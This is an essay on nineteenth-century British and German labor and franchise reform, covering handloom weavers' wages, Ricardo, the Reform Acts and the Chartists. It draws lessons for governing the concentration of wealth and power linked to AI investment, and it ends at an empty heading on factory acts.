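# Lessons from nineteenth-century labor reform for governing AI-driven concentration of economic power

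## Industrial wealth in the nineteenth century and AI wealth today

Between about 1800 and 1914, laws and workers' own organizations limited the power of factory owners and large companies in industrial countries. Britain passed factory acts that restricted working hours and set minimum working ages. Trade unions won the right to bargain and to strike. Germany introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, injury and old age, the United States outlawed monopolization, and several governments began to tax large fortunes more heavily than small ones.

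All of these measures dealt with economic power, the ability to set terms for other people by controlling something they need. In 1830 this was usually a job in a mill. By 1900 it could also be the only railway line out of town. Today it may be compute, the chips and data centers that companies need to train and run AI models.

Writers on AI often cite this history, but *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) argues that most of them treat it superficially. One problem is that the term "the Industrial Revolution" covers two economies that worked quite differently.

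### Two industrial economies

From about 1770 to 1850, the British textile economy ran on machines that spun and wove cotton. Its mills were large for their time but small compared with a modern company. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the early mills at several hundred workers, with some soon reaching 1,000 to 1,500. Mill owners competed hard with each other, and invention did not guarantee wealth. Richard Arkwright made a fortune from factory spinning, while Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, died poor.

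The corporate economy of about 1870 to 1914 grew up around railways, steel, oil and electricity. Single firms reached national size, and in the United States competitors combined under common control in what people then called trusts, the best known being Standard Oil. Trusts had power over both workers and customers, whereas a mill owner in 1820 had power over workers but little over customers, who could buy from other mills.

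Workers also fared differently in the two economies. In the textile economy, new machinery mostly took over tasks that people already did. Acemoglu and Johnson date the shift away from this pattern to the railway age, which began in the 1830s, but find that new kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850, when industry started hiring for design, maintenance and clerical jobs that had barely existed before. The corporate economy was better for wages than the textile economy but worse for competition.

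Schneider and Vipond think the earlier period, from 1750 to 1850, is the better guide to AI. It may have displaced workers on a scale unmatched since, and its inventors tried to replace workers' muscle and dexterity just as AI companies now try to replace their pattern recognition and routine judgment. That argument is about work. The trusts look like the closer match on ownership, because a few very large firms pay for most of the data centers.

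### The handloom weavers

Spinning was mechanized before weaving. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Crompton's mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but it still had to be woven into cloth by people working at home on handlooms. The 1780s and 1790s became the weavers' golden age, when they reputedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings, or 480 old pence.

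Then pay collapsed. The figures below come from series that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910 and that Acemoglu and Johnson use (d means pence).

| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
| Average weekly pay, whole industry | 200d | 108d |

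This happened in the country's most successful industry. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of British output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13, and by 1814–16 it made up 42 percent of exports by value.

The pay figures are rough. Weavers earned by the piece, so income varied between households, and they probably worked longer hours as rates fell. Much of the evidence also reached Parliament through weavers who were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate their hardship. But witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts, and the purchasing-power figures that a parliamentary committee gathered in 1835 are hard to dismiss. By those figures, a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

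Handloom weavers stayed in their trade partly out of pride, or at least a dislike of factory discipline, but mostly because they had nowhere else to go. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, machines had already taken over much of the spinning, and Lancashire had no other booming trade. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* points out that handloom weavers outnumbered factory workers in cotton until 1833. In 1850, 40,000 of them were still at their looms.

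The dates make it hard to blame the weavers' ruin on the power loom alone. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Pay had already fallen by more than half while home weavers still outnumbered factory weavers by more than twenty to one. Acemoglu and Johnson blame automation, but they also describe a trade that was easy to learn and took little money to enter, and 56,000 more people had entered it since 1806. Crowding probably caused a good part of the early fall in pay. Power looms, which numbered at least 100,000 by 1833, then kept pay from ever recovering.

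### Why output per worker can rise while pay does not

Many economists have assumed that anything that raises productivity will eventually raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson call this the "productivity bandwagon", and their objection rests on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which is what an employer weighs when deciding whom to hire and at what wage. In a shed full of power looms, the average worker produces a lot of cloth, but an extra worker may add very little.

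In the standard textbook formula for output the two always move together. Write output as Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the general level of technology and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The average product of labor is then Y/L and the marginal product is (1−a)·Y/L, so anything that raises one raises the other in the same proportion. Automation breaks the link because it hands tasks from labor to capital, which amounts to raising a. If workers receive their marginal product, then (1−a) is also the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the relation becomes simple:

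pay per worker = labor share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, so pay is 60. New machines raise output per worker to 150 and cut the labor share to 36 percent. Pay falls to 54, and the owners' income per worker rises from 40 to 96.

That outcome is not inevitable. Automation can make a product so much cheaper that the industry, or an adjacent one, hires more people for the tasks that remain. Mechanical spinning created the weavers' golden age in this way. When weaving was mechanized, there was no adjacent industry to hire more people in the same way. Cheaper cloth did not help much either, since clothing was a small part of what households bought. Technology that creates new kinds of work, as the railways did, is a stronger remedy.

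Acemoglu and Johnson add that even when technology favors labor, workers may not share in the gains if they have no way to press for them. British workers before 1832 had neither the vote nor a legal right to bargain as a group. In this account, shared prosperity requires both new tasks and bargaining power, and Acemoglu and Johnson think both were missing until well into the century. They also argue that the direction of technology is a choice, which responds to incentives and to who holds power. That claim is harder to test than the rest, because it is not obvious that anyone in 1810 could have chosen a loom that favored labor.

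### Ricardo changes his mind, and Thompson changes the question

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, at first favored machinery. The first edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in 1817, did not discuss the harm it might do to workers, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In a new chapter in the third edition, in 1821, he said his opinion had changed considerably. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, that the same cause that raised the country's net revenue might "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer." By net revenue he meant profits and rents, which could grow even as employers spent less on wages. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labor.

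Nobody has found exactly when Ricardo changed his mind. John Barton, who wrote on the condition of laborers, had put much the same argument to him in 1817 and Ricardo had rejected it, so Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that he changed his mind because of events. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on the committee that examined poor relief. In August of that year, soldiers killed people while breaking up a rally for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Discontented weavers had been prominent in the reform movement. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is only a reasonable guess. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues also give the new chapter a milder interpretation than most, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and, eventually, more demand for labor.

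Ricardo wrote about pay and employment, while the historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, written in the early 1960s, asked who controlled the work. A weaver at home decided when to start and stop, and the family worked and ate together. Some weavers were closer to small traders than to employees, since they sold cloth rather than their time. In the mill, the owner set the hours and the pace. Power looms also let owners replace skilled men with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to order about, and employers in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. In Thompson's account, a person who entered the factory sank from being self-motivated, however poor, to being a servant or "hand".

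Thompson was a Marxist who mourned the loss of cottage work, and Acemoglu and Johnson themselves warn against idealizing what came before the factory. But the distinction between income and power holds without the nostalgia. In 1820, a handloom weaver who found a place in a mill would have earned about a quarter more but lost nearly all say over the working day. A wage series would show the gain in income but not the loss of power.

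### When did wages turn upward?

Historians have long disputed whether the rest of the British working class stagnated along with the cotton workers, and much of the dispute is about the price of bread. The economic historians Charles Feinstein, Robert Allen and Gregory Clark broadly agree on what workers earned in money, and they agree that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) were flat until the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. They disagree about how much real wages rose from 1815 to 1851. Clark finds a rise of 51 percent, Allen 25 percent and Feinstein 21 percent. Clark's figure is a little over 1 percent per year, and Allen's is about 0.6 percent.

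Clark inferred bread prices from wheat prices because he thought loaves had become worse, which would make recorded bread prices misleading. Allen used the recorded prices, arguing that they refer to a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson review the dispute at length and side with Allen. They seem right, because Clark offers no direct evidence that bread got worse, and Allen can explain in other ways why bread and wheat prices diverged, such as cheaper milling. Allen did accept Clark's figures for rents, so the preferred series is a compromise, although it is much closer to Feinstein's.

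Clark's estimates show real wages starting to climb in the 1810s, while Allen's and Feinstein's show little growth before the middle or late 1820s. Everyone accepts steady growth from the middle or late 1830s, though disease and bad housing kept city life grim until at least the 1850s. Handloom weavers' real pay fell steeply whichever price index is used, so even on an optimistic view of the period, a weaver who was twenty in 1806 could have grown old before the benefits arrived. Cotton factory workers saw little real gain between 1820 and about 1850.

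### AI wealth in late 2026

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is on investment. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) writes that capital spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other sector, above all in housing construction and manufacturing.

Krugman argues that AI could hold down wages even without replacing a single worker. Data centers need a great deal of capital and employ very few people, so money that moves into them from housing or factories lowers the demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth, and perhaps falling real wages, but no mass unemployment. His forecast depends on AI investment continuing to crowd out other investment.

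The US labor share is at its lowest in Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which go back to 1947. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. A separate Commerce Department measure, which divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half. The two measures have different denominators, so the gap between 52.8 and 49.6 does not indicate a sudden drop. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest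 Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

On present evidence, AI caused little of the decline in labor's share. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a table of the bureau's data, shows the share falling 1.8 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, which implies a level of roughly 53.8 percent in mid-2025. About ten of the eleven points lost since 2000 had already been lost by then. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) traces the decline to the early 2000s, with an especially sharp drop during the financial crisis, and finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones. It also finds that the decline happened within industries, and that almost none of it came from output shifting from labor-heavy industries to others.

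Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline in labor's share of income since 2000 reflects business owners who changed their firms' legal form to save tax, so that income once counted as pay became profit. ITIF's *The false panic over workers declining share of income* rejects the alarm more broadly, but the remaining two-thirds of the decline is still large.

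Bernstein also gives a formula that applies the handloom problem to modern data, in which the change in the labor share equals pay growth minus inflation and productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the labor share fell by 1.6 percent and productivity rose by 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). This implies that pay grew by about half a percent after adjusting for the prices of what businesses sell. Unlike the weavers' pay, American workers' pay is rising, but much more slowly than their productivity.

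The evidence on jobs is less clear. In a November 2026 speech at Yale University, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and cited some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was substituting for younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

Wealth at the top was growing long before AI mattered. The 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list held a combined $92 billion in 1982 and $6.6 trillion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Krugman's *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*. Krugman's *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* also cites economist Gabriel Zucman's view that wealth at the very top is now much more concentrated than at the peak of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of the trusts. Krugman openly opposes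 the very rich, but the Forbes totals do not depend on his views. AI has since added to these fortunes by lifting share prices, but it did not create the class of people who hold them, whereas in cotton the new machines made many of the new fortunes.

### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration means that a few firms or people hold a large share of income, control over productive assets, or political influence, and it matters which. The labor share crudely measures concentration of income. Control over productive assets means deciding what the looms, refineries or data centers do and who may use them. An office worker may own a small stake in Alphabet through a pension fund, and so draw income from AI, without having any say over how the company uses its compute.

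The three need not move together. In the cotton towns of 1820, mill owners received the gains and controlled the machines, but there were many competing owners, and landowners still dominated Parliament. The trusts gave a few people control of whole industries. With AI, control is the least settled of the three. Barr said at Yale that much depends on whether AI companies keep competing, which could make the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", or whether a handful of winners collect the returns.

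Political influence is already concentrated, and this trend also began before the AI boom. Billionaires supplied almost 20 percent of US campaign spending in 2024, according to Krugman, but played little direct part in campaign finance as late as the 2000s. Krugman describes a spiral in which wealth buys favorable policy, above all low taxes, and the policy produces more wealth. If that is right, an increase in one kind of concentration will tend to increase the others, and a reform that addresses only one may not last.

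Any reform, whether in 1833 or 2026, can be judged by whether it relieves hardship and whether it reduces the owners' power. Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in the 1840s relieved hardship in the mill towns, because cheaper foreign grain lowered the price of bread and families ate better. But mill owners could still set hours, fix wages and dismiss anyone who objected.

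## Why those in power agreed to reform

Parliament could limit what mill owners did to their workers, but in 1830 very few workers could vote in its elections. England had about 344,000 voters in a population of 13 million. Manchester elected no member of Parliament (MP), while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, elected two. Aidt and Franck report in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that in 188 of the 244 English constituencies, a patron or the government had some control over the seat, or nobody had contested it since 1802.

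The men who benefited from this system nevertheless voted to change it. Over the next century, Parliament extended the right to vote in four main steps.

| Reform act | Adult men with the vote afterwards | Main groups added |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 11.8% | |
| 1832 | 17.4% | Middle-class householders, larger tenant farmers |
| 1867 | 33% | Urban working men |
| 1884 | about 55% | Farm laborers |
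| 1918 | all | Remaining men, most women over 30 |

The shares come from *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022), and other estimates differ a little. LSE's *History of General Elections*, for example, puts the share of men who still could not vote in 1885 at about 40 percent. Women and people under 21 could not vote at all in the nineteenth century, and Spychal estimates that they made up about 75 percent of the population (*How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform*, 2026).

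Historians disagree about whether these acts were concessions, meaning rights or payments that people in power grant because they think refusing would be worse for them. Some think fear forced the elite to accept reform, while others think part of the elite wanted it for its own reasons.

### Why give votes instead of money?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. A frightened elite could instead hand out money and keep political power for itself. But according to the paper, people may refuse the money if they know it can stop as soon as the danger passes, whereas the vote is hard to take back.

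Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority, and each year has four steps.

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible this year. Usually it is not, because the poor are disorganized.
2. The elite either gives everyone the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, which pays for an equal grant to every person.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital and leaves the elite with nothing.
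4. If everyone has the vote, the poor majority sets the tax, in this year and in all later years.

Taxes have a ceiling, because above a certain rate the rich would move their capital into uses that the state cannot tax.

These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's equations. Eight people in ten are poor. Without taxes, a poor person earns 50 a year and a rich person 300. At the highest workable tax, 40 percent, a poor person gets 70 and a rich person 220. After a revolution that destroys about half the country's capital, a poor person gets 60.

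In a year of unrest, the poor therefore compare 60 a year for good with whatever the elite offers. The vote brings 70 a year for good, so it prevents a revolution. A promise of payments brings 70 this year but only 50 in any later year when the danger has passed. If people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any later year, the promise is worth the same as a steady income of

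70 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 20

If a revolt is possible in one year out of five, this comes to about 56, and the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If a revolt is possible every other year, it comes to 61, and they accept the money instead. The outcome changes when a revolt is possible in about 44 percent of years.

The model predicts that the elite will grant votes only when workers are dangerous now and expect to be weak later. Surprisingly, this makes a well-organized working class less likely to win the vote. If workers can threaten the elite nearly all the time, the elite has to keep paying them, so workers can believe its promise to continue. Those payments relieve hardship but, unlike votes, do not shift power.

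Two of the model's assumptions fit the history badly. The right to vote was not always permanent, since French lawmakers took it away from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after the revolution of 1848 had brought universal male suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson also note that, in their model, giving the vote to a minority of the poor is not a commitment, because the rich can still outvote them. This was the case in Britain after 1832, when more than four-fifths of men still could not vote. Acemoglu and Robinson sensibly suggest adding a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reform, but then the 1832 act becomes a deal with the middle class rather than a commitment to the poor.

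### Repression as the alternative

The 2000 model also leaves out soldiers. Basu and colleagues build on an idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, that elites accept democracy when the cost of tolerating their opponents is lower than the cost of repressing them. A simple version needs only four quantities, all except the first measured as shares of the elite's income. Let p be the chance of a successful revolt, L the loss it would cause, R the cost of repression and C the cost of a concession. If repression and concession would each remove the danger, the elite concedes only when

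C < p × L and C < R

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a revolt that would cost the elite 80 percent of its income. The expected loss is 16 percent, so a concession that costs 12 percent is better than doing nothing. But if using troops to repress the revolt would cost only 10 percent, the elite will do that instead.

Small changes can reverse the elite's decision to repress rather than concede. If unreliable soldiers raise the cost of repression to 14 percent, the concession is cheaper. It is also cheaper if repression only halves the chance of revolt, since the elite then pays 10 percent for the troops and still faces an expected loss of 8 percent. Reformers can also make the concession smaller, since an elite that refuses to pay 12 percent may agree to 8. AI might make repression cheaper, which would make the elite less likely to concede even if people were just as angry.

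No government in 1830 knew any of these numbers, so what counted was what voters and politicians feared.

### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, which were taking away their winter work. The riots spread across southern and eastern England. Laborers burned haystacks and farmhouses, extorted money, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". Harvests had been poor. Most rioters seem to have wanted work and better wages, and to have cared little about Parliament.

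The riots peaked in November, the month Earl Grey formed a government of Whigs, the party that favored limited reform. Grey told the House of Lords that the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This remark is the most quoted evidence for the fear theory, but it is weak by itself. Grey had to persuade lords who disliked reform, and the Whig leaders had wanted a modest version long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

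Better evidence comes from the general election of April to June 1831, which was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each English constituency. They compared this count with the share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals, who supported the bill. They adjusted for how the constituency had voted in 1826, whether a patron controlled it, and what work people did there.

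Aidt and Franck estimate that each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Across England, that share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and by this estimate the riots account for 5.2 points of the rise. Aidt and Franck call this about half, but 5.2 out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, the difference in the reformers' share was about 14 points.

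A third method dealt with the possibility that riots broke out where people already leaned toward reform. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used walking time from there to predict how many riots a place would have. This gave 2.5 points per riot, about five times the first estimate. This estimate deserves less weight than the others, because distance from Sevenoaks also measures how far a place lies from the southeast. Once they added latitude and longitude, walking time predicted the riots only weakly.

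The study's checks are more persuasive than any single estimate. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1826 election or in the 1830 election, held just before the riots spread. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no clear difference either. Voters seem to have reacted to what they saw themselves rather than to a national mood.

The act gave no vote to the farm laborers whose riots had frightened voters, and the Whig government used troops to suppress those riots. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders from allying with the rural and urban poor. If so, the government in 1831 combined repression with concession, repressing the laborers while making a concession to another group.

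### A majority of one

Grey had called the election because the bill had passed its second reading in the House of Commons in March 1831 by only 302 votes to 301. Two more English votes against it would have stopped it. Aidt and Franck give fear a smaller role in their study of that vote than in their study of the election.

A study of 466 English MPs compared their votes on the reform bill with events in the places they represented. Rural riots had no effect. Urban riots did when considered alone, with an additional 10,000 rioters in an MP's county making a vote for the bill 24 percentage points more likely. But when riots, petitions and peaceful reform meetings were analyzed together, only the petitions and meetings still had an effect.

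The two studies are compatible, because voters in market towns lived close to the Swing riots, while many MPs spent the winter in London. Peaceful pressure is also hard to separate from fear. Riots and reform meetings often happened in the same counties, and a peaceful crowd of 100,000, like the one that met in Warwickshire in May 1830, might make an MP wonder what it would do if Parliament refused reform.

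Self-interest mattered too. The bill took seats from small boroughs and gave some to industrial cities, but it also raised the number of county seats, where landowners had great influence, from 80 to 144. MPs for county seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other MPs. Industrialists were twice as common among its supporters as among its opponents. Landowners and manufacturers disagreed about much else, including the tariff on grain, but the bill gave something to both. A later amendment helped landowners further by giving the vote to tenants who, as Hachette Learning notes, usually voted as their landlords told them.

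The House of Lords held out longest. It rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned the following May when the deadlock continued. Riots broke out in the industrial towns, and King William IV promised to create enough new Whig lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords gave way to keep their majority. Aidt and Franck also cite a study by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, which found that the yield on government debt rose before the act and fell soon after it. This suggests that investors, at least, had taken the danger seriously.

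### Three million signatures

The Chartists' failure suggests that mass pressure alone was not enough to produce reform. Their People's Charter of 1838 demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot, annual elections, constituencies of equal size, pay for MPs and an end to the property requirement for MPs. The movement was mostly working class, and its petitions were among the largest Parliament had ever received. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition*, *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions* and *1848 Chartist Petition*.

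| Petition | Signatures | MPs for | MPs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 1.28 million | 46 | 235 |
| 1842 | 3.3 million | 49 | 287 |
| 1848 | 5.75 million claimed, just under 2 million counted | 17 | 222 |

In May 1842 the Commons voted not to let the petitioners speak. History of Parliament (2018) attributes this partly to the riots that accompanied that year's general strike, but the strike came after the vote.

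The refusals did not surprise the Chartists. A handloom weaver in Preston said in 1839 that nobody who signed had ever thought the legislature would grant the Charter (Chase 2019, *What Did Chartism Petition For?*). They petitioned anyway because the law restricted most political agitation, and meeting to organize a petition was one of the few plainly legal forms of it. Collecting signatures also built the movement. In Tavistock, a Devon borough with 247 voters in 1832, canvassers went to almost every door and collected 1,366 names.

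The Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor warned in 1839 that "a million of petitions would not dislodge a single troop of dragoons". Parliament refused the Chartists' petitions, and the authorities quickly put down the unrest that followed each refusal. After an armed rising in South Wales in November 1839, a court sentenced three of its leaders to death, a penalty later reduced to transportation for life. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) cite a near-consensus among historians that a revolution in Britain had no chance of success in 1848.

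All the terms of the simple formula were against the Chartists. They asked for far more than the 1832 act had given, so Parliament had more to lose by conceding. Troops stayed loyal, so the government could repress the movement with little risk. The middle class already had the vote and mostly did not join them. Petitions could tip the outcome in 1831 because the government itself wanted reform and a few votes in Parliament could decide the matter. The Chartists faced a Parliament largely united against them, and none of their petitions won the support of more than 49 MPs.

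By 1918, Parliament had enacted all of the Chartists' demands except annual elections, but these reforms were only loosely connected to Chartism. When the Whig politician Lord John Russell urged Parliament in the 1850s to give better-off workers the vote so that radicalism would not revive, the Commons saw no need to do so.

### Party competition in 1867 and after

By 1866 the mood had changed. A sharp economic downturn had caused hardship, two national reform societies had formed, and in July a reform meeting in Hyde Park turned into a fight with the police. The Liberals, successors to the Whigs, had just proposed a moderate extension of the franchise. Conservatives and right-wing Liberals defeated it, the government fell, and the Conservatives took office without a majority. Their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, then carried a more radical bill than the one his party had helped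 defeat. It raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties thought reform had become inevitable and each wanted to write the terms. In their reading, Disraeli succeeded in keeping more seats in the counties, where Conservatives were strong, than a Liberal bill would have left there. They reject the explanation that he extended the vote because he hoped the new voters would be grateful. The 1867 Reform Act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the boroughs, where Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, and the Conservatives lost the next election in 1868.

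A party that loses an election may still have tried to win it, as Acemoglu and Robinson admit. But party rivalry cannot explain the timing of reform. Between 1859 and 1865, the Liberal and Conservative leaders had agreed not to raise the franchise in Parliament, so something outside the parties must have brought the issue back. Unrest probably did that, and party competition then decided how far the bill extended the vote.

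Liberal and Radical politicians organized many of the 1884 protests to put pressure on their own Whig allies, so the protests are harder to read as a threat from below.

To avoid explaining each act by whatever happened just before it, Basu and colleagues collected 300 Commons votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918, including failed proposals, and used them to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted to enfranchise a share of men more than 50 percentage points higher than Conservatives did. In both parties, MPs from very unequal constituencies wanted a share 10 to 20 points lower than MPs from very equal ones, apparently because poor voters in unequal constituencies would have more reason to tax the rich.

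Acemoglu and Robinson argue, by contrast, that inequality encourages reform because it makes a revolution more attractive. Both effects can be real, since greater inequality makes it more dangerous for those in power to refuse reform but also means they lose more by agreeing to it. According to the figures that Acemoglu and Robinson use, which are not very reliable, income inequality in England and Wales rose until about 1871 and then fell. The rise fits their theory for the 1867 act, while the fall fits the theory of Basu and colleagues for the acts of 1884 and 1918.

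The final step to votes for all men came after the First World War had persuaded many reluctant Conservatives to support it. Basu and colleagues think the war gave those in power more to lose by continuing to deny some men the vote. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations to win votes for women, but Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that anyone saw this as the start of a revolution. They credit the reform to changing social values instead, and add that votes for women were not expected to move much income from rich to poor.

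### Reform for the elite's own benefit

Lizzeri and Persico argue that a majority of the elite could want a wider franchise even if the poor posed no threat. In their account, a candidate in a small electorate could buy swing voters with jobs, contracts and cash. The rest of the elite paid for these favors and received little in return.

Bribing voters becomes too expensive as the electorate grows. A politician with £1,000 can give £10 each to 100 voters, but only two shillings each to 10,000. A sewer or a clean water supply serves all of them at once, so public services become the cheaper way to win. Wealthy voters who had received no bribes benefit from the change.

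British cities badly needed such services. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial towns was 29 years, and the cholera epidemic of 1831–32 killed 32,000 people. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of all public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, with much of the money going to sewers, water and paved roads. The 1832 act was also openly meant to curb corruption. Its preamble, in the British Parliament's *Electoral Reform Bills*, lists "divers abuses" in the choice of MPs and the expense of elections as problems to correct.

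The spending figures fit poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. If extending the vote committed the rich to sharing their income, payments to the poor should have risen after 1832. Instead, poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Redistribution grew only decades later, after working men had the vote, and most clearly from 1906.

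But the same figures do not show that anyone passed the reform acts in order to build sewers. Basu and colleagues think better services were a result of extending the vote, not the reason for it. The dates support their view, since local spending surged well after 1832. Lizzeri and Persico present their theory as a complement to the explanation that elites feared revolution. It is most useful for explaining why some well-off voters did not mind reform.

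### Religious campaigners and official inquiries

Some of the pressure on Parliament had little to do with anyone's income. Around 1830, the average English constituency sent 2.5 petitions against slavery and 1.7 for parliamentary reform, according to data in Aidt and Franck's election study. Churches and chapels drove much of the antislavery campaign. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, so moral pressure succeeded partly because taxpayers covered the owners' losses. Evangelical Tories also helped lead the campaign for shorter factory hours, with support from landowners who had no mill profits to lose.

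Parliamentary inquiries gave campaigners evidence that was hard to dismiss. In 1832, according to Chase, one witness told a Commons committee on factory labor that silk mill owners had made child workers sign a petition against factory reform. But an inquiry could also lead to laws its witnesses would not have wanted. A royal commission that examined the causes of the Swing riots reported in 1834, blaming low wages and unemployment in 300 of 410 cases. The same year, Parliament passed a new poor law that made relief harder to get.

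Campaigners and inquiries probably affected which harms Parliament took up, and they had more success with child labor and slavery than with the distribution of power. Their influence is harder to measure than that of riots, because there is no record of where people's moral views changed.

### Germany: votes without control

Germany seems to fit Acemoglu and Robinson's odd prediction best. It had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement, so its elite faced a lasting threat. In their account, this made the elite's promise of continued payments believable. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, which the chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped would reconcile workers to the state, but it did not become a full democracy until 1919.

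German men already had the vote, which complicates this account. After 1870, all men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, at a time when only a third of British men could vote for theirs. But the German parliament lacked power. It could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Prussia, by far the largest state, also kept a system that sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid, which gave a few rich men as much weight as the mass of poor ones.

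A larger share of people could vote in Germany than in Britain, but German voters had much less control over their government. Counting voters alone would make Germany seem the more democratic country. It is also hard to test whether the frequency of revolutionary threats explains the German outcome, because nobody has an independent measure of how often German workers could have revolted. A reliable army may explain it just as well. The German elite gave up control only in 1918, when the army collapsed and revolution looked imminent.

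Sweden followed a similar timetable. Its Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and gave way in November 1918, after the revolutions in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home. Aidt, Leon and colleagues find the same pattern of reform under threat in nineteenth-century Europe and later in Africa (*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

### Which causes fit which reforms

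The evidence that fear of revolution led elites to accept reform is strongest for Britain in 1831–32 and for Germany and Sweden in 1918–19. Fear may be almost enough to explain reform in Germany, because the elite had lost its means of repression. It is not enough to explain reform in Britain. Fear helped elect a reforming majority there in 1831, but by then the government already wanted reform, petitions had moved wavering MPs, and a bill had offered landowners additional seats.

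Unrest explains when the 1867 act passed, and party competition explains how far it extended the vote. The 1884 act owed more to party competition, and the 1918 act owed more to the First World War. The elite's wish for better public services may have softened opposition in 1832, but the evidence that it caused any of the acts is weak.

Each British act had supporters in Parliament who expected to gain from it, or at least to lose less than they would under a rival bill. The Chartists could offer those in power no such incentive, and they were not threatening enough to force reform without one.

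## Factory acts and inspectors

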